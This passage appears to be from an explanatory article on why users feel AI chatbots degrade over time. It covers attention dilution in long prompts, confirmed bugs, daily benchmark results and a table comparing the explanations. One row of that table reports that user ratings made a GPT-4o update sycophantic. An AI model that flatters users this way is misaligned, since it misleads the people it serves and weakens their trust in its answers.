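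A longer prompt makes it harder for the model's attention layers to pick out the part that matters. Suppose one earlier token is relevant to the next word and its attention logit is 10 higher than that of each of n other tokens. The softmax then gives the relevant token this share of the attention:

share = e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n)

| Other tokens in the prompt | Attention on the relevant token |
|---|---|
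| 1,000 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 100,000 | 18% |
| 1 million | 2% |

The relevant token is as easy to distinguish from each other token as before, but there are many more tokens. Real models do better than this because they have many attention heads and developers train them on long texts.

Models have also quickly improved at retrieving information from long prompts. Codersera's *OpenAI May 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 retrieved the right information 74.0% of the time with prompts of 512,000 to 1 million tokens, compared with 36.6% for GPT-5.4. This large difference shows that the effect of prompt length depends heavily on the model.

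Few chats get anywhere near 512,000 tokens, which is longer than several novels combined, so a decline after twenty messages usually needs another explanation. Earlier mistakes stay in the prompt, and the model may build on them. Old instructions can conflict with new ones. Once a conversation gets too long for the product, the software's summary of it may leave out an important detail. This limit varies by product. Codersera advises developers to plan for 400,000 tokens if their agents must work in both OpenAI products it compares, since the other 600,000 are available only through the API.

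The decline in long conversations is often real, but tiredness isn't the cause. Pasting the whole conversation into a new chat should bring the same problems back, whereas starting with a short, accurate summary should help. Pausing can make things worse if the software is faulty, as with the Claude Code bug that affected only idle sessions.

### "Nothing changed except the users"

Skeptics argue that people are impressed by a new model at first, then notice its flaws or give it harder work. In *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, Willison (2023) thought this more likely than a real decline in GPT-4. If the skeptics are right, scores on a fixed set of tasks should stay level while complaints increase.

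Ordinary variation can strengthen the impression that a model has got worse. In the tests by Zahran and colleagues, changing only the date switched a median of 6.6% of answers between right and wrong, while overall accuracy moved by about 2 points. Someone who repeats 20 saved questions a few months later should expect one or two results to change, even with the same model. The gains and losses mostly cancel, so a user who remembers only the new failures will mistakenly see a decline.

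Users were right about several major declines in 2025 and 2026. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (August 2025), Willison wrote that complaints about declining quality often turn out to be unfounded, but that this time Anthropic had confirmed 56.5 hours of degraded answers from Opus 4.1. In April 2026, he concluded that complaints about Claude Code were also justified. Anthropic had called a reasoning bug that affected idle sessions a corner case, but Willison estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

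According to Editor J's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, OpenAI's Codex lead acknowledged in May 2026 that two bugs had made GPT-5.5 worse in Codex over the previous 48 hours.

In the Claude Code case, users also noticed problems that Anthropic's own tests had missed. Anthropic says that people who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples made the fixes possible.

Many other complaints have no confirmed cause. The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026) collected Reddit posts from one week in late August 2026. Users wrote that Perplexity had "gotten lazy", that some providers had weakened DeepSeek and that Claude had become terse. Others objected to higher prices, tighter usage limits or the loss of a favorite model. These changes can make a subscription worse without affecting the quality of any answer.

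A daily test, *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026), happened to be running at the time. It gave 16 models about 100 short tasks, such as identifying birds and decoding words, between August 17 and 31. Scores fluctuated enough to change the models' rankings from day to day, but no model got steadily better or worse. The two DeepSeek models fluctuated most, so their users may have had better results on some days than on others.

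This is weak evidence against the complaints. The researchers tested the models through APIs rather than the apps people use, ran some of them once a week or less, and didn't include Perplexity. They also marked a correct answer wrong if the model added extra text, so the test partly measured how well the models followed formatting instructions, as the 2023 study of GPT-4 did.

In an earlier trial, Cummins-Mburu and colleagues saw GPT-5.6 Sol's score dip slightly from July 26 to 27. OpenAI announced changes to the model on July 29. The dip may have been an early sign of those changes, but ordinary fluctuations could also explain it.

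Nobody has measured what share of complaints are justified. Confirmed faults are easier to find because companies publish reports about them, but usually not about complaints that lead nowhere. The confirmed cases show that a sudden rise in similar, specific complaints deserves an investigation. They also show that users are better at noticing a decline than at identifying its cause. In spring 2026, many users correctly noticed that Claude Code had gotten worse but blamed a shortage of computing power, when the actual causes were two deliberate product changes and a bug.

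### The explanations side by side

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company weakened the model to save money | Unannounced drops in quality and less computing per answer | Anthropic deliberately lowered default effort in March 2026 but told users. Published investigations found no secret switch to a weaker model. | Partly right about cost and speed trade-offs, unproven as a secret plan |
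| It picked up bad habits from users | Gradual decline for everyone, without a new release | Chats don't change the weights, but user ratings helped make a GPT-4o update sycophantic. | Wrong about direct learning, sometimes right about later versions |
| AI inbreeding made it worse | Each new model knows fewer rare facts | Newer models recall more facts. Less varied answers probably come from fine-tuning. | No good evidence so far, and can't explain sudden declines |
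| It slows down in December | Shorter or worse answers with December dates | Lynch found answers 5% shorter, but replications conflicted. Later tests found date effects without a seasonal pattern. | Real complaints, unproven explanation |
| It gets tired in long conversations | Decline with work done and recovery after rest | Accuracy can fall as the prompt grows, and software may drop or summarize earlier text. | Real effect, wrong cause |
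| Only the users changed | Level scores while complaints increase | GardenBench found no steady trends over two weeks, but developers confirmed real faults in 2025 and 2026. | Plausible for some complaints, wrong as a general rule |
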